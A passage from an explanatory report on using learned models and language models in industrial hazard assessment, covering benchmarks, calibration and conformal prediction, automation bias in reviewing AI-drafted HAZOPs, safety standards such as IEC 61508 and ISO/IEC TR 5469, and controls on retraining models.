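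A smaller benchmark tests whether models notice several readings that are high at once but individually within limits. Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, wrote 60 indoor-air scenarios and gave them to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and versions of DeepSeek and Kimi. Twenty tested combined readings, using a rule from occupational hygiene that adds each concentration C as a fraction of its limit L:

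E = C₁/L₁ + C₂/L₂ + … + Cₙ/Lₙ

A mix of pollutants is a cause for concern when the readings, each divided by its limit, add up to more than 1. In one example, carbon monoxide, carbon dioxide, fine particles and organic vapours were each at about 80% of their limits, which gives a total of about 3.2. Iqbal reports that the models consistently gave no warning in such cases, although they were almost perfect at spotting a single reading above its limit.

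The detailed scores are less stark. DeepSeek got 0.59 out of 1 for recommending suitable actions in the combined cases, so it must often have suggested some precaution. The scoring for recognising the need for precautions was so strict that no model got more than 0.25, even when one reading was plainly over its limit. The addition rule is also meant for substances with similar effects on the body, and it is doubtful that the substances in this mixture have similar effects. The benchmark identifies a weakness worth testing for in current models, but a plant that needed the sum could calculate it with one line of ordinary code.

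### Fast substitutes for physical calculations

Learned models that replace a physical calculation are easier to test, because engineers can produce as many correct answers as their computing time allows, without waiting for an accident. For a gas release, they run both the learned model and the detailed simulation on new combinations of hole size, pressure and wind speed, and compare the results. If the learned model puts the edge of the flammable cloud at 90 metres and the simulation puts it at 100, the error is 10 metres.

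The new combinations have to include the conditions that matter. Suppose that, for one release, the simulated distance in metres is 400 divided by the wind speed in metres per second. Engineers fit a random forest, which averages similar training cases, to speeds from 2 to 8. The forest could be almost perfectly accurate in that range. At 0.5 metres per second, the simulation gives 800 metres, but the forest gives about 200, the distance for the slowest wind in its training data. The Buncefield cloud formed in still air, so a fuel depot's operator could not ignore this error. The software can check whether each input is within the training range and run the full simulation if it isn't.

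Only measurements of real releases can show whether the simulation itself is right. As with the simulated tank fires described earlier, a close match between the model and the simulation does not show this.

Water boiling on a nuclear fuel rod carries heat away efficiently until the flow of heat per unit of surface reaches a limit called the critical heat flux. Beyond this limit, steam covers the surface, and the rod can quickly become hot enough to be damaged. The limit depends on the pressure, the flow of water and the shape of the channel. Engineers have no complete theory of it and rely on formulas and tables fitted to experiments, which makes predicting it a natural task for machine learning.

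The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency runs a benchmark for such predictions. Jean-Marie Le Corre of the reactor company Westinghouse summarised its first phase at a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) workshop in September 2025. The programme, on the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* page, lists the talk but gives no error figures.

A low average error would be encouraging, but a safety analyst would also need to know whether the predictions tend to be too high or too low. Suppose a rod gives off 100 units of heat and a model puts the limit at 130. If the true limit is 100, the apparent 30% margin does not exist. A model that underestimated the limit by the same amount would waste some of the reactor's capacity but would not endanger the fuel. The lesson from the leak detector also applies here. Measurements from one test rig are likely to resemble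 each other, so a convincing test would keep whole experiments, or a whole range of pressures, out of the training data rather than random points.

### Calibrated probabilities and conformal prediction

A model that is sometimes wrong can still be useful if its estimates of uncertainty are reliable. Engineers check whether its probabilities are calibrated by grouping past predictions by probability and comparing each group with how often the predicted events happened. Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful, since a model that gave every tank filling the same average probability of a stuck gauge would be calibrated but wouldn't show which fillings were riskier.

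A model can also lose its calibration when the plant changes. For a gauge that stuck in 1 filling out of 100, a flag from the anomaly detector described earlier meant a 14% chance that the gauge was stuck. If the gauge wears until it sticks in 5 fillings out of 100, a flag means a 46% chance, even though the detector works exactly as before. Software that still displays 14% then understates the chance of a stuck gauge by a factor of about three.

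Conformal prediction takes a different approach and puts a range around each prediction. Engineers take n past cases that they did not use for training, and list how far the model's prediction was from the outcome in each. To get a range that fails no more than a fraction α of the time, they find:

q = the k-th smallest past error, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

The range is the new prediction plus or minus q, and the method guarantees that:

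P(outcome is within the range) ≥ 1 − α

With 99 past fillings and α = 0.1, k is 90. If the 90th smallest error was 2 centimetres, a predicted rise of 20 centimetres becomes a range of 18 to 22. If the new filling is like the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds regardless of how the model works or how accurate it is, but a poor model produces a wide range.

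The guarantee holds only on average over all cases. If 1 filling in 20 is a start-up, the range could be right for 95% of ordinary fillings and wrong for every start-up, and still meet its 90% target. The formula also needs at least 9,999 past cases to give a range that fails no more than once in 10,000 times. With fewer, it gives a range of unlimited width. Overlapping windows from one filling do not count as separate cases.

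The proof also assumes that the new case and the old ones are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability would be the same in any order. A new flow meter breaks this assumption, and so does an accident of a kind that has never happened before. Before Buncefield, a range based on past vapour cloud explosions could have covered 95% of them and still excluded an explosion far more severe than anyone had reason to expect. The 95% would have been correct for explosions like those in the records, but the formula could not have shown that Buncefield would be different.

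Some versions of the method widen the range after a run of misses. This suits the tank's level, which the model predicts every ten minutes, so errors from a faulty flow meter would show up within hours. It does little for major explosions, because one would have to happen at a depot before the range widened.

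## Whether analysts do better or worse with a model's draft

A hazard missing from a model's draft does most harm when its readers miss it too. Supporters of model-written hazard studies expect engineers to catch such gaps, while sceptics expect them to search less for hazards. Both could be right, depending largely on when the engineers see the model's output and how much time they have.

### Four ways to divide the work

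Siddique's *The Competence Shadow* distinguishes four arrangements. For the storage tank, they would work like this:

| Arrangement | Who does what |
|---|---|
| Model first | The model drafts the HAZOP worksheet, and engineers review it |
| Separate work | Engineers and the model each write a worksheet without seeing the other's, and someone merges the two |
| Clerical help | Engineers find the hazards, and the model formats the rows and checks valve numbers against the diagram |
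| People first | Engineers finish their own worksheet, then ask the model what is missing |

Siddique calls model-first work the unexamined default in current research. It also seems to save the most time. Separate work saves none, because the company still runs a full workshop and then merges two lists.

Using a model for clerical tasks is safe only if those tasks don't change the analysis. A model asked to tidy the tank's worksheet might merge "gauge sticks" and "delivery goes to the wrong tank" into one row, which would hide the fact that the alarm protects against only one of them.

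When people write the first draft, the model may repeat their oversights. If the engineers treated the tank as separate from the rest of the pipeline network, a model asked to extend their worksheet may do the same.

### The competence shadow

Siddique's "competence shadow" is the narrowing of an engineer's thinking after reading a model's analysis. A draft can cause it even if every row is correct. The theory has four mechanisms, each with a number for how much of the engineer's ability survives:

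| Mechanism | Example for the tank | Value assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Scope framing | The draft discusses the gauge, so nobody thinks about flow changes elsewhere in the network | 0.8 of possible failures stay in view |
| Attention allocation | Checking the draft's rows takes up most of the effort | 0.3 of the effort goes into looking for new hazards |
| Confidence asymmetry | An engineer suspects that the alarm shares the gauge, but drops the point because the draft calls the alarm independent | 0.7 of findings that conflict with the draft survive |
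| Time compression | Managers cut the study from 40 hours to 24 because a draft exists | 0.6 of the time remains |

Multiplying the four values gives s = 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.10. If the model finds a share M of the real hazards, one person working alone finds a share H, and k people review the draft, the share found in the end is:

Q = M + (1 − M) × [1 − (1 − sH)ᵏ]

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one reviewer finds a hazard that the draft omitted. In Siddique's example, the model finds 65% of the hazards and an engineer working alone finds 85%. At a site with 100 hazards, the draft lists 65. The engineer's ability to find the other 35 falls to a tenth of normal, so the engineer finds about 3 of them and the study ends with 68. Without the draft, the same engineer would have found 85. With the draft but no shadow, the total would have been about 95.

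### Checking the model's arithmetic

Siddique chose these values as plausible and says that nobody has measured them in safety work. The assumption about attention matters most, lowering the result from 89% to 72% on its own. Under it, an engineer who spends 30% of the effort on searching finds 30% as much. That is probably too harsh, because people tend to find the obvious hazards early. But the hazards that a model omits may be harder to find than average, which would make the true result worse.

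The formula also gives the share of hazards that a draft must find for the reviewed study to match the engineer working alone. The first version of the paper prints this threshold as 0.74, but its own formula gives 0.84. A draft that found 74% of the hazards would leave the reviewed study at 76%, below the 85% that the engineer finds alone. The draft has to be almost as good as the engineer because, under the theory's assumptions, review adds very little.

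Siddique's comparison of the four arrangements is also uneven. The example of separate work uses three analysts, whereas the example of reviewing a draft uses one. Three reviewers would raise the reviewed draft from 68% to 73%. Only the reviewers of a draft lose 40% of their time, too. Siddique has a reason for this, which is that managers who see a model finish a first analysis in minutes will want to shorten the schedule. But managers could do the same to a team that goes first. Here are the published results beside the same formulas with one analyst throughout:

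| Arrangement | As published | One analyst, full time | One analyst, 40% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 85% | 85% | 51% |
| Model first | 68% | 70% | 68% |
| Separate work | 88% | 84% | 76% |
| Clerical help | 84% | 84% | 50% |
| People first | 90% | 90% | 67% |

When engineers have their full time, reviewing a draft is clearly the worst choice. When they have 40% less, it is about as good as having the engineer go first and much better than having no model. The exact figures in the last column mean little, because they rely on Siddique's assumption that an engineer's findings fall in proportion to the time available. The main practical decision for a company is still whether to protect its engineers' time, whichever arrangement it picks.

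The formula is flawed, because it gives 84% for separate work. A merged list contains everything the engineer found, so it must cover at least the engineer's own 85%. The assumed blind spots shared by people and the model are too large to be consistent with the other numbers.

These errors don't undermine the basic idea, but they show the value of measuring what share of the hazards missed by a draft reviewers then find. If a draft finds 65% of the hazards, reviewers must find 57% of the rest to match an engineer who finds 85% alone. Siddique's values imply that one reviewer finds about 9% of the missed hazards.

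### Automation bias in medicine and aviation

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and search less for what it missed. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, separates two kinds of error. In an error of omission, people overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when an engineer assessing the tank never thinks of a misdirected delivery. In an error of commission, people follow the machine's wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when the engineer accepts the alarm as independent while holding a cable diagram that shows otherwise.

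Most measurements come from medicine. Stein reviews several studies, and AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes another, in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases.

| Medical task | When the help was good | When the help was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors diagnosing hospital patients | Accuracy rose 2.9 to 4.4 points | Accuracy fell 11.3 points |
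| Junior doctors reading heart traces | No figure | Accuracy fell from 57% to 48% |
| Doctors assessing chest pain with GPT-4 | Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for one patient group and from 63% to 80% for another | No figure |
| Nurses judging how worrying a patient's condition was | Performance improved by 53% to 67% | Performance became much worse |

Going by the first row, a hospital that did not know whether its model was accurate or biased would need to be roughly 72% to 80% sure it was accurate before the expected benefit outweighed the harm. Explanations of the biased model's answers helped little. Doctors' accuracy fell by 9.1 points with explanations and 11.3 points without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

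Pilots who had said they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert shut one down in a simulator. This suggests that asking engineers whether they check drafts carefully is not a reliable way to judge a review process. According to the reviews that Stein cites, experts are less prone to automation bias than novices but still show it.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to a hazard study. Most of the medical tests measured whether people followed a wrong answer, whereas the worst failure in a HAZOP is usually a row missing from the worksheet. Doctors and pilots also had seconds or minutes to decide, while a HAZOP team has days. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, a paper from the Halden nuclear research project in Norway, Bye (2026) expects human oversight to be easier in work away from the control room, because people have time to think through the implications.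 Stein agrees that slow work reduces the pressure, and adds that written justifications and several layers of review can catch errors. But slow work also lets people get used to a tool that is usually right. After a year of good drafts, a reviewer may start to assume that a hazard missing from the draft does not exist.

Working in a team may not help much either. In one experiment that Stein cites, teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that the automation had failed to flag. Each member may assume that another has checked. If HAZOP teams behave like this, the 73% calculated for three reviewers is too high, because it holds only if they search independently.

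There is little evidence from safety analysis itself. Stein describes direct evidence from nuclear regulatory review as limited because few regulators yet use AI in this way. The closest thing to a measurement is an unplanned result in Raeisdanaei and colleagues' study of aircraft brakes, in which reviewers accepted all 22 scenarios that GPT-4o had based on hazards from other systems. This looks like automation bias, but it could also be careless reviewing, since no comparison group judged the same scenarios from a human author. A field experiment on consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, cited by Siddique, found that the same AI tool improved performance on some tasks and worsened it on others.

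### Expert feedback in the "Clever Hans" study

Iyenghar brought ChatGPT into full agreement with the reference assessments in four machinery cases: a motorised gate, a driverless transport vehicle, a weaving machine and a printing press. Details of the method weaken that result further.

The prompts contained part of the answer. The gate prompt told ChatGPT to focus on crushing and shearing injuries, the two hazards in the reference assessment, and suggested a pressure-sensitive edge that stops the gate. Iyenghar then credited ChatGPT with finding 100% of the hazards. The printing press prompt named all three safety functions in the reference assessment.

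The experts also kept giving feedback until ChatGPT's answers matched the reference, so any model that eventually followed the feedback would have reached complete agreement.

The follow-up prompts named some protective measures and asked how these changed the performance level required of the safety controls. In three of the four cases, ChatGPT lowered a rating from d to c. This corrected an error for the gate, but for the vehicle and the printing press it made a correct rating too lenient, and the experts had to restore the stricter level. ChatGPT may have taken the question as a hint that the level should fall, as the horse took cues from its questioner. An engineer at a real plant has no reference answer to check the new rating against.

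The study suggests that the arrangement saves time. Iyenghar estimates that work on the gate took 30 minutes instead of an hour, and work on the vehicle took 35 minutes instead of 90. But no separate group of engineers did the same work unaided, and the experts who rated the results came from innotec, the safety consultancy where Iyenghar worked.

### Losing the ability to check

An engineer who can find 85% of hazards today may find fewer after several years of correcting drafts. Reviews would then get worse even if the drafts stayed the same. An engineer who noticed the decline might rely more on the drafts and so get even less practice.

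The clearest experiment on this comes from programming, where the AI company Anthropic ran a randomised trial in which software developers learned to use an unfamiliar code library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant finished only slightly faster, a difference that was not statistically significant. According to Scientific American, the trial had 52 participants, who averaged 50% with the assistant and 67% without it in a quiz straight afterwards. The gap was especially wide on questions about diagnosing errors in code, the skill someone reviewing a model's work needs most.

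How well people learned depended on how they used the assistant. The researchers identified six patterns of use, and in three of them people stayed mentally engaged and learned well despite the help. This supports the idea that a company can protect its engineers' skills by changing how they work with a model. The trial measured how well people learned something new in a single session, so it bears more directly on junior engineers who have never run a HAZOP than on experts whose skills might fade.

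Bye asks whether, in the longer term, nuclear operators who only monitor and review will still be able to step in when something goes wrong. The worry is greatest for a generation that has never done the work by hand, though Bye offers no measurements. In Britain, HSE plans to study how cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work to a machine, affects people in major hazard and critical infrastructure industries. HSE lists the project, ThinkSHARP, as work for 2026/27 and reports no findings so far.

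### Remedies proposed for nuclear reviews

Stein recommends that a qualified reviewer form an initial judgement before seeing the model's output. This is similar to having the reviewer and the model work separately, and Siddique cites research in which making people think before accepting an AI's answer significantly reduced their reliance on it. Because an independent judgement is expensive, Stein would require it only for conclusions that matter to safety. For the tank, an engineer might judge independently whether the alarm, the trip and the level control can fail together, and let the model draft the rows about minor drips. But someone has to list the conclusions that matter in advance, and a hazard missing from the draft will not be on that list.

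Manual reviews on a fixed schedule are meant to preserve skill. Staff would do selected reviews without AI, much as pilots practise flying with failed automation. The company would need to keep the older tools and procedures in working order. The manual reviews could also provide evidence of a problem if staff regularly find hazards by hand that the AI-assisted reviews miss.

Stein would also monitor the reviewers. A company could track how often they change the model's output, but a falling rate may mean either that the reviewers have stopped looking or that the model has improved. Blind tests can distinguish the two. Someone plants known errors in a draft, counts how many the reviewers catch, and removes the rest before anyone relies on the study. The number of planted errors has to be fairly large, because a drop from 18 of 20 caught one year to 15 of 20 the next could easily be chance.

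Bye suggests a more radical version, in which a language model gives operators a random mixture of good and bad advice to keep them alert, but admits that the idea may be too wild. Bad advice in a control room could cause an accident, whereas in a hazard study it would waste some time.

Personal accountability also seems to help. In experiments that Stein cites, people who felt personally accountable for the result made fewer errors of both kinds, while having to comply with a procedure did not have the same effect. Making one engineer accountable for the independence of the tank's alarm is therefore likely to work better than adding a box for the whole team to tick.

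All of these measures take work. Researchers at the University of York warn that building the necessary checks around a generative AI tool may take an effort closer to that of developing custom software than to that of using an off-the-shelf program. Any estimate of the time that drafting saves should include that effort. A company should also record which arrangement it used for each part of a study because, as Siddique points out, two identical FMEA tables may come from very different amounts of human thought.

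### A trial with hazards removed from the drafts

A controlled trial could measure the shadow directly. Researchers would randomly assign experienced HAZOP teams to one of the four arrangements or to work without a model. The teams would assess plants whose hazards are unusually well known from later incidents, as in the trial proposed earlier for testing the models themselves.

The drafts should be artificial. Researchers would start from a worksheet that contained all the known hazards and delete some at random, so that a hazard missing from one team's draft appeared in another's. They could then compare how often teams find a hazard when they have no draft with how often they find it when their draft omits it. Without random deletion, a low score might only mean that models omit the hazards that are hardest to find. Some drafts would contain 65% of the hazards, others 80% or 95%, which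 would show how complete a draft must be before teams do better reviewing it than working without one. That threshold would remain useful as models improve, whereas a test of one model would soon be out of date.

The researchers would also plant false safeguards, such as an alarm wrongly described as independent, to measure errors of commission. They would test every arrangement once with equal working hours and once with 40% fewer, since Siddique's comparison depends heavily on time. The main score should weight each hazard by the harm it could do.

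The number of teams a trial needs depends on the size of the effect it is meant to detect. Suppose that coverage has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points among teams using the same arrangement. The trial would then need about seven teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 17-point loss in Siddique's example. Detecting a 5-point loss would take about 63 in each group, which is probably more than any single company could provide. A first trial could therefore be small and still test whether the loss is as large as Siddique suggests.

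Skill loss would take longer to measure. The same teams could spend a year using their assigned arrangement and then analyse a new plant without a model. If those who had reviewed drafts found fewer hazards than those who had worked unaided, the company would have to weigh that loss against the hours saved.

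## What would justify relying on a learned risk model

The amount of evidence a company requires before relying on a learned model should depend on what happens if the model is wrong. A model that formats a report can do far less harm than one used to justify removing a safety trip. *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Muhlheim, Ramuhalli and colleagues, 2023) takes a similar position on American nuclear stations, where the requirements for an AI system depend on its function and on the safety class of the equipment it affects.

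### Matching the evidence to the use

For the storage tank, the demands might rise like this:

| Use of the model | What an error could do | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Format the HAZOP report | Merge two causes or drop a row | A comparison of every row before and after |
| Suggest scenarios to a full HAZOP team | Waste time or distract the team | A record of how many suggestions were valid |
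| Set the level control's failure rate | Make the tank look safer than it is | Predictions that match the failures at sites left out of training |
| Replace the trip | Let the tank overflow | Reliability as good as the trip's, independence from the other layers, and control over later changes |

A company needs little evidence to use a model for suggesting scenarios, as long as the team still does its usual search. If the company shortens the workshop, it needs to know what share of the serious hazards the model finds.

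A failure rate is easier to test. Suppose a model estimates the rate for this make of gauge at 0.05 a year instead of 0.1. Over 500 tank-years at other sites, the lower rate would produce about 25 failures, with a 95% chance of between 16 and 35. The old rate would produce about 50, so the count could be used to distinguish the two rates. A British fuel depot still couldn't claim the lower rate, because of the limit on ordinary control systems.

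Removing a protection layer is much harder to justify. Suppose the owner takes out the trip because a learned overfill predictor now warns the operator when the tank is nearly full. About once in 100 years, the level control fails and the operator also misses the alarm. If an operator who misses the alarm also misses the predictor's warning, the tank overflows once in 100 years instead of once in 10,000, even if the predictor is never wrong. The fire frequency rises from 3 in 100,000 to 3 in 1,000 per year. To replace the trip, the predictor would have to close the valve itself, and the owner would need the same evidence as for any trip, about 300 successes in a row.

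### Tools, peer review and physical codes

Engineers already have ways to justify relying on software and calculations that they cannot check line by line, but each method fits learned risk models poorly in a different way.

IEC 61508 is the main international standard for electronic safety systems such as the tank's trip. It divides the software tools engineers use to develop these systems into three classes. T1 tools, such as text editors, produce nothing that ends up in the safety system's code. T2 tools, such as test programs, can miss a fault but cannot create one. T3 tools, such as compilers, produce output that ends up in the code. For a T3 tool, the company needs evidence from past use or testing that the tool conforms to its specification, or another way to control the failures it could cause.

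A language model that drafts a HAZOP seems to count as a T1 tool, because a worksheet contains no code, so under the standard it would need no more evidence than a text editor. But if the draft wrongly counts the alarm as independent of the gauge, the company may decide it doesn't need a trip, and the trip's code would never be written. Treating the model as a T3 tool would not solve the problem, because nobody can write a full specification of a correct hazard study. A long record of use would not help much either, because it would look just as good if the model had missed hazards that nobody had yet noticed.

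American nuclear companies use peer review for probabilistic risk assessments. Engineers from outside the project compare the assessment with a standard from ASME and the American Nuclear Society, and record findings for the company to resolve. They can follow an event tree branch by branch and ask where each failure rate came from. This would work well for a fault tree drafted by a language model, because reviewers could read the whole tree. It would work less well for a failure rate from a neural network, because they could examine the data and the result but could not trace how the network got from one to the other.

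Engineers check physical codes, such as the programs that calculate how a reactor cools after a pipe breaks, against tests of single processes and of scaled-down plants. They then state the range of conditions that the tests cover. Between the test points they rely partly on the conservation of mass and energy, which the code's equations enforce. A learned model may violate these laws. It could predict the tank's level correctly at inflows of 400 and 600 cubic metres an hour, yet at 500 predict a rise that requires more petrol than the pipeline delivered. Engineers can test for that error, but they have no equivalent check on a learned estimate of how often operators miss alarms.

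### Design intent and edge cases

NCC Group's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* argues more generally against treating learned models like ordinary software. Adelard, a safety consultancy, prepared the report for Britain's nuclear regulator and issued the final version in March 2026.

In ordinary software, an engineer can trace a requirement, such as sounding an alarm when a tank is 90% full, to a line of code and then to a test of that line. A learned predictor has no such line, and its training records act as its specification. If those records include no case of a gauge sticking while a tank fills, nobody has specified how the predictor should respond. Correcting this gap is also harder, because adding records of stuck gauges changes the predictor's response to every other kind of filling and may introduce new errors.

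Testing cannot easily make up for this. Testers of ordinary software concentrate on boundaries. If the alarm stays silent at 89% and sounds at 91%, they can read the code and conclude that it will also sound at 95%, but a learned model may fail at 95% for no visible reason. Testing every case is impractical. If a predictor has ten inputs and testers divide each into ten ranges, there are 10 billion combinations, which would take more than 300 years to test at one per second.

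NCC Group concludes that an AI component cannot currently achieve the same demonstrated reliability as conventional software, except perhaps in the simplest applications. That seems too pessimistic for modest reliability claims. If a company picks 300 fillings at random from those the predictor will be used on, and the predictor handles all of them correctly, the result supports a failure probability of 1 in 100, regardless of what is inside the model. But safety depends on the unusual fillings. If a worn gauge sticks in 1 filling out of 100, a random sample of 300 would include only about three with a stuck gauge. The company would have to collect or simulate many more of these and show that they resemble real ones.

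The report's remedy is to justify the whole system, not just the model. A company can argue that the plant can withstand the model's failures, that something else catches them, or that the model removes more risk than it adds. The tank's owner could use the first argument for a predictor that only gives an extra warning, since the alarm and the trip would both remain. Even then, the operator might rely on the predictor and pay less attention to the alarm. If the chance of missing the alarm rose from 1 in 10 to 2 in 10, and the predictor gave no warning in those cases, the fire frequency would double.

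### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and the TS 22440 series

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical report, TR 5469, on this problem in January 2024. India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It notes that some safety standards explicitly forbid AI, and offers a way to classify each use. The tank examples here are new:

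| Level | Where the AI is | Example on the tank |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, making its decisions | A model closes the valve in place of the trip |
| A2 | In the safety system, without making its decisions | A model checks the trip's sensor for faults |
| B1, B2 | Only in the development of the safety system | A model helps engineers to design the trip |
| C | Outside the safety system, with an indirect effect on it | A predictor's warnings make it less likely that the trip has to act |
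| D | Outside, and kept separate from it | A model writes the monthly fuel report |

The same overfill predictor moves from level C to level A1 if the company removes the trip and connects the model to the valve. Under this classification, the company must therefore reconsider the evidence when it changes how the model is used, even if it does not change the model.

The technology falls into one of three classes. Engineers can develop Class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II technology needs additional methods, which are already known, while Class III technology has no known set of sufficient methods yet. Most deep learning models fall into Class II or III. A model may keep learning in service only at level D.

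TR 5469 also ties the test data to the hazard study. For the overfill predictor, its four criteria would mean that:

- every hazardous scenario in the study, such as a stuck gauge, appears in the data
- the data cover the reasonable variations, such as a gauge that sticks early or late in a fast or slow filling
- there are enough varied examples of each
- small changes in the readings do not change the result

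This is a much better test than average accuracy, but it is only as complete as the hazard study. If the study omits deliveries through a second inlet, the test data may omit them too, and the predictor will pass without being tested on them. A company that used a language model to draft the study would be relying on one learned model to determine what another is tested on.

The report is also a poor fit here because it deals with safety functions such as the trip. Level B2 only loosely describes a model that estimates how often the tank overflows and so influences whether the company installs a trip.

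ISO and IEC are developing a successor, TS 22440, with three parts covering requirements, guidance and examples. *Artificial intelligence*, a summary of the first part by the German standards body DIN, describes a scope that extends to AI that engineers use to verify safety functions as well as to design them. That could matter for a model that reviews a hazard study. In contrast, BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence* describes a standard for cars with no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI.

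Progress has been slow. The third part was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. The route to AI in safety systems is longer than people first expected, and crucial methods may still be missing, according to the summary of a talk from exida, a functional safety company.

### A HAZOP of the overfill predictor

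Engineers can also apply their hazard methods to the model itself. Chambers (2025), in *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, adapts HAZOP, LOPA, fault trees and FMECA, a version of FMEA that scores each failure. The paper adds guide words such as "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift", and applies them to a driverless vehicle in a factory. Chambers is a scientist at HSE, but the proposal is not HSE policy.

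Suppose the tank's predictor uses the starting level, the flow meter and the valve positions to forecast when the tank will be full, and warns the operator ten minutes before. Three rows of its worksheet might read:

| Guide word | Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation failure | Forecast ignores petrol from a second inlet | No filling in the training data used both inlets | Tank fills sooner than forecast | Withhold the forecast when both inlet valves are open |
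| Overconfidence | Display shows "full at 04:40", although past forecasts were up to 15 minutes late | Testers reported only the average error | Operator returns at 04:30, when the tank may already be overflowing | Show the earliest likely time |
| Drift | Forecast is 71 minutes, but the tank will be full in 60 | Worn flow meter reads 15% low | The warning comes just after the tank overflows | Compare the forecast with the gauge during every filling |

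In each case the alarm and the trip are the remaining safeguards. An ordinary HAZOP might well have found the worn meter by applying "less" to the flow reading. The unfamiliar inlet is a better example of what the new guide words add, because every instrument is working and the fault comes from a gap in the training data.

Some of the recommendations in Chambers's worksheet need care. For drift, Chambers suggests, among other things, a control strategy that adapts, but a model that changes itself in service is even harder to justify. For overconfidence, Chambers suggests explaining the model's confidence scores and adding estimates of uncertainty. NCC Group warns against relying on such scores in operation, because there is little evidence that they match the probability that the model is right. The operator's display should therefore use errors measured in past fillings.

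In the FMECA, Chambers multiplies scores for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. An attack on the vehicle's sensors scores 10 × 2 × 8 = 160, the lowest of the four failures listed. If the likelihood were 3 instead of 2, the score would be 240 and the attack would rank second. Nobody has a failure rate for attackers, so the likelihood score is a guess, and the ranking depends on it. An attacker who lowered the tank's flow readings would cause the same late warning as a worn meter, but could wait for a night when the tank was nearly full.

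In the LOPA, Chambers starts with a navigation error once in ten years and credits four layers with stopping a collision: the vehicle's own anomaly detection (which fails 1 time in 10), an operator's remote override (1 in 10), a separate laser-based system (1 in 100) and an emergency stop button (1 in 10). The result is one collision in a million years, ten times better than the target. But according to the worksheet, the anomaly detection may fail together with the main AI if both learned from similar data. Without credit for that layer, the result only just meets the target. The override and the button both need an operator to act, and if the same person is responsible for both, also counting them as one layer makes the result ten times worse than the target.

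Chambers concludes that companies cannot assume layers are independent when AI is involved, and the multiplication shows why this matters. But the example is conceptual and leaves out hardware faults. It also does not show that teams find more hazards with the new guide words than with the old ones.

### Retraining as a plant modification

At Flixborough, a company changed its plant without calculating whether the change was safe. Process companies now have procedures for reviewing and approving modifications, and retraining a model should go through them too. NCC Group points out that even presenting the same training data in a different order can significantly change the resulting model. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, recommends version control for the data, the algorithms and any outside software.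 If technicians replace the tank's flow meter and the owner wants to retrain the predictor, the procedure might be:

| Step | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Freeze | The training records and their order, the training program, the fitted model, the warning threshold and the list of instruments |
| Log | The reason for retraining, what changed, and every forecast with the version that made it |
| Retest | Every scenario in the hazard study, including those that have nothing to do with the flow meter |
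| Approve | An engineer outside the training team compares the old and new versions and keeps the old one ready to restore |

A better average score is not enough for approval. Suppose the old version got 50 of 1,000 test fillings wrong and the new one gets 40 wrong. The new version may have corrected 35 old errors and added 25 new ones. If the new errors include the fillings with a stuck gauge, the tank is less safe.

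A model needs a review when a flow meter it relies on is replaced, even if nobody retrains the model, because it was tested on readings from the old meter. TR 5469 recommends that developers list such triggers for review in advance and write a "model change protocol" that sets out how to respond to each.

Whether these rules conflict with the case for continuous updating depends largely on the kind of model. When the tank's owner updates a failure rate with the gamma formula, anyone can work out beforehand how one more failure will change it. The company could approve the formula once and let the rate rise automatically, but require a person to approve any fall. Nobody can predict the effect of one more record on a neural network in this way, so each new version needs its own tests. The American standard for nuclear risk assessments similarly treats new data for an existing method as maintenance,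 while a new method can require another peer review.

A company cannot freeze a language model that runs on a vendor's computers, because the vendor may change or withdraw it. A later change to the model does not make a finished hazard study worse if engineers have checked every row of the worksheet and searched for missing ones, since the plant relies on the worksheet and not on the model. The company needs to repeat its tests before using the new version for the next study.

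### Whether people face the same demands

Supporters of learned models can fairly object that nobody asks this much of human experts. HAZOP leaders do not have to demonstrate a coverage rate, the teams that assessed the ammonia store disagreed by orders of magnitude, and British depots often borrow their figure for missed alarms. Excessive demands can also do harm if they keep out a model that would have prevented an accident. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Kindermann (2025), who heads functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, expects that engineers who use AI in a safety system today would have to defend that choice after an accident, but that one day they might have to defend not using it.

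The difference shrinks if the evidence required depends on the credit a company claims. If the company claimed only that its model matched the tank's operator, who stops 9 failures in 10, it would need to show about 30 successes in a row, a tenth of the number required for the trip. Fairness would then require similar evidence about the operators, which a depot could collect from drills and alarm logs.

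There is still good reason to hold a model that many sites share to a higher standard. Suppose 500 depots each have an engineer with a 1 in 10 chance of wrongly treating the alarm as independent. If the engineers' errors are unrelated, about 50 depots will be affected. A shared model with a 1 in 20 chance of the same mistake would affect fewer depots on average, 25 instead of 50. But if the model treats every depot alike, either none of them has the error or all 500 do. The vendor could correct all 500 at once if someone found the error before a tank overflowed.

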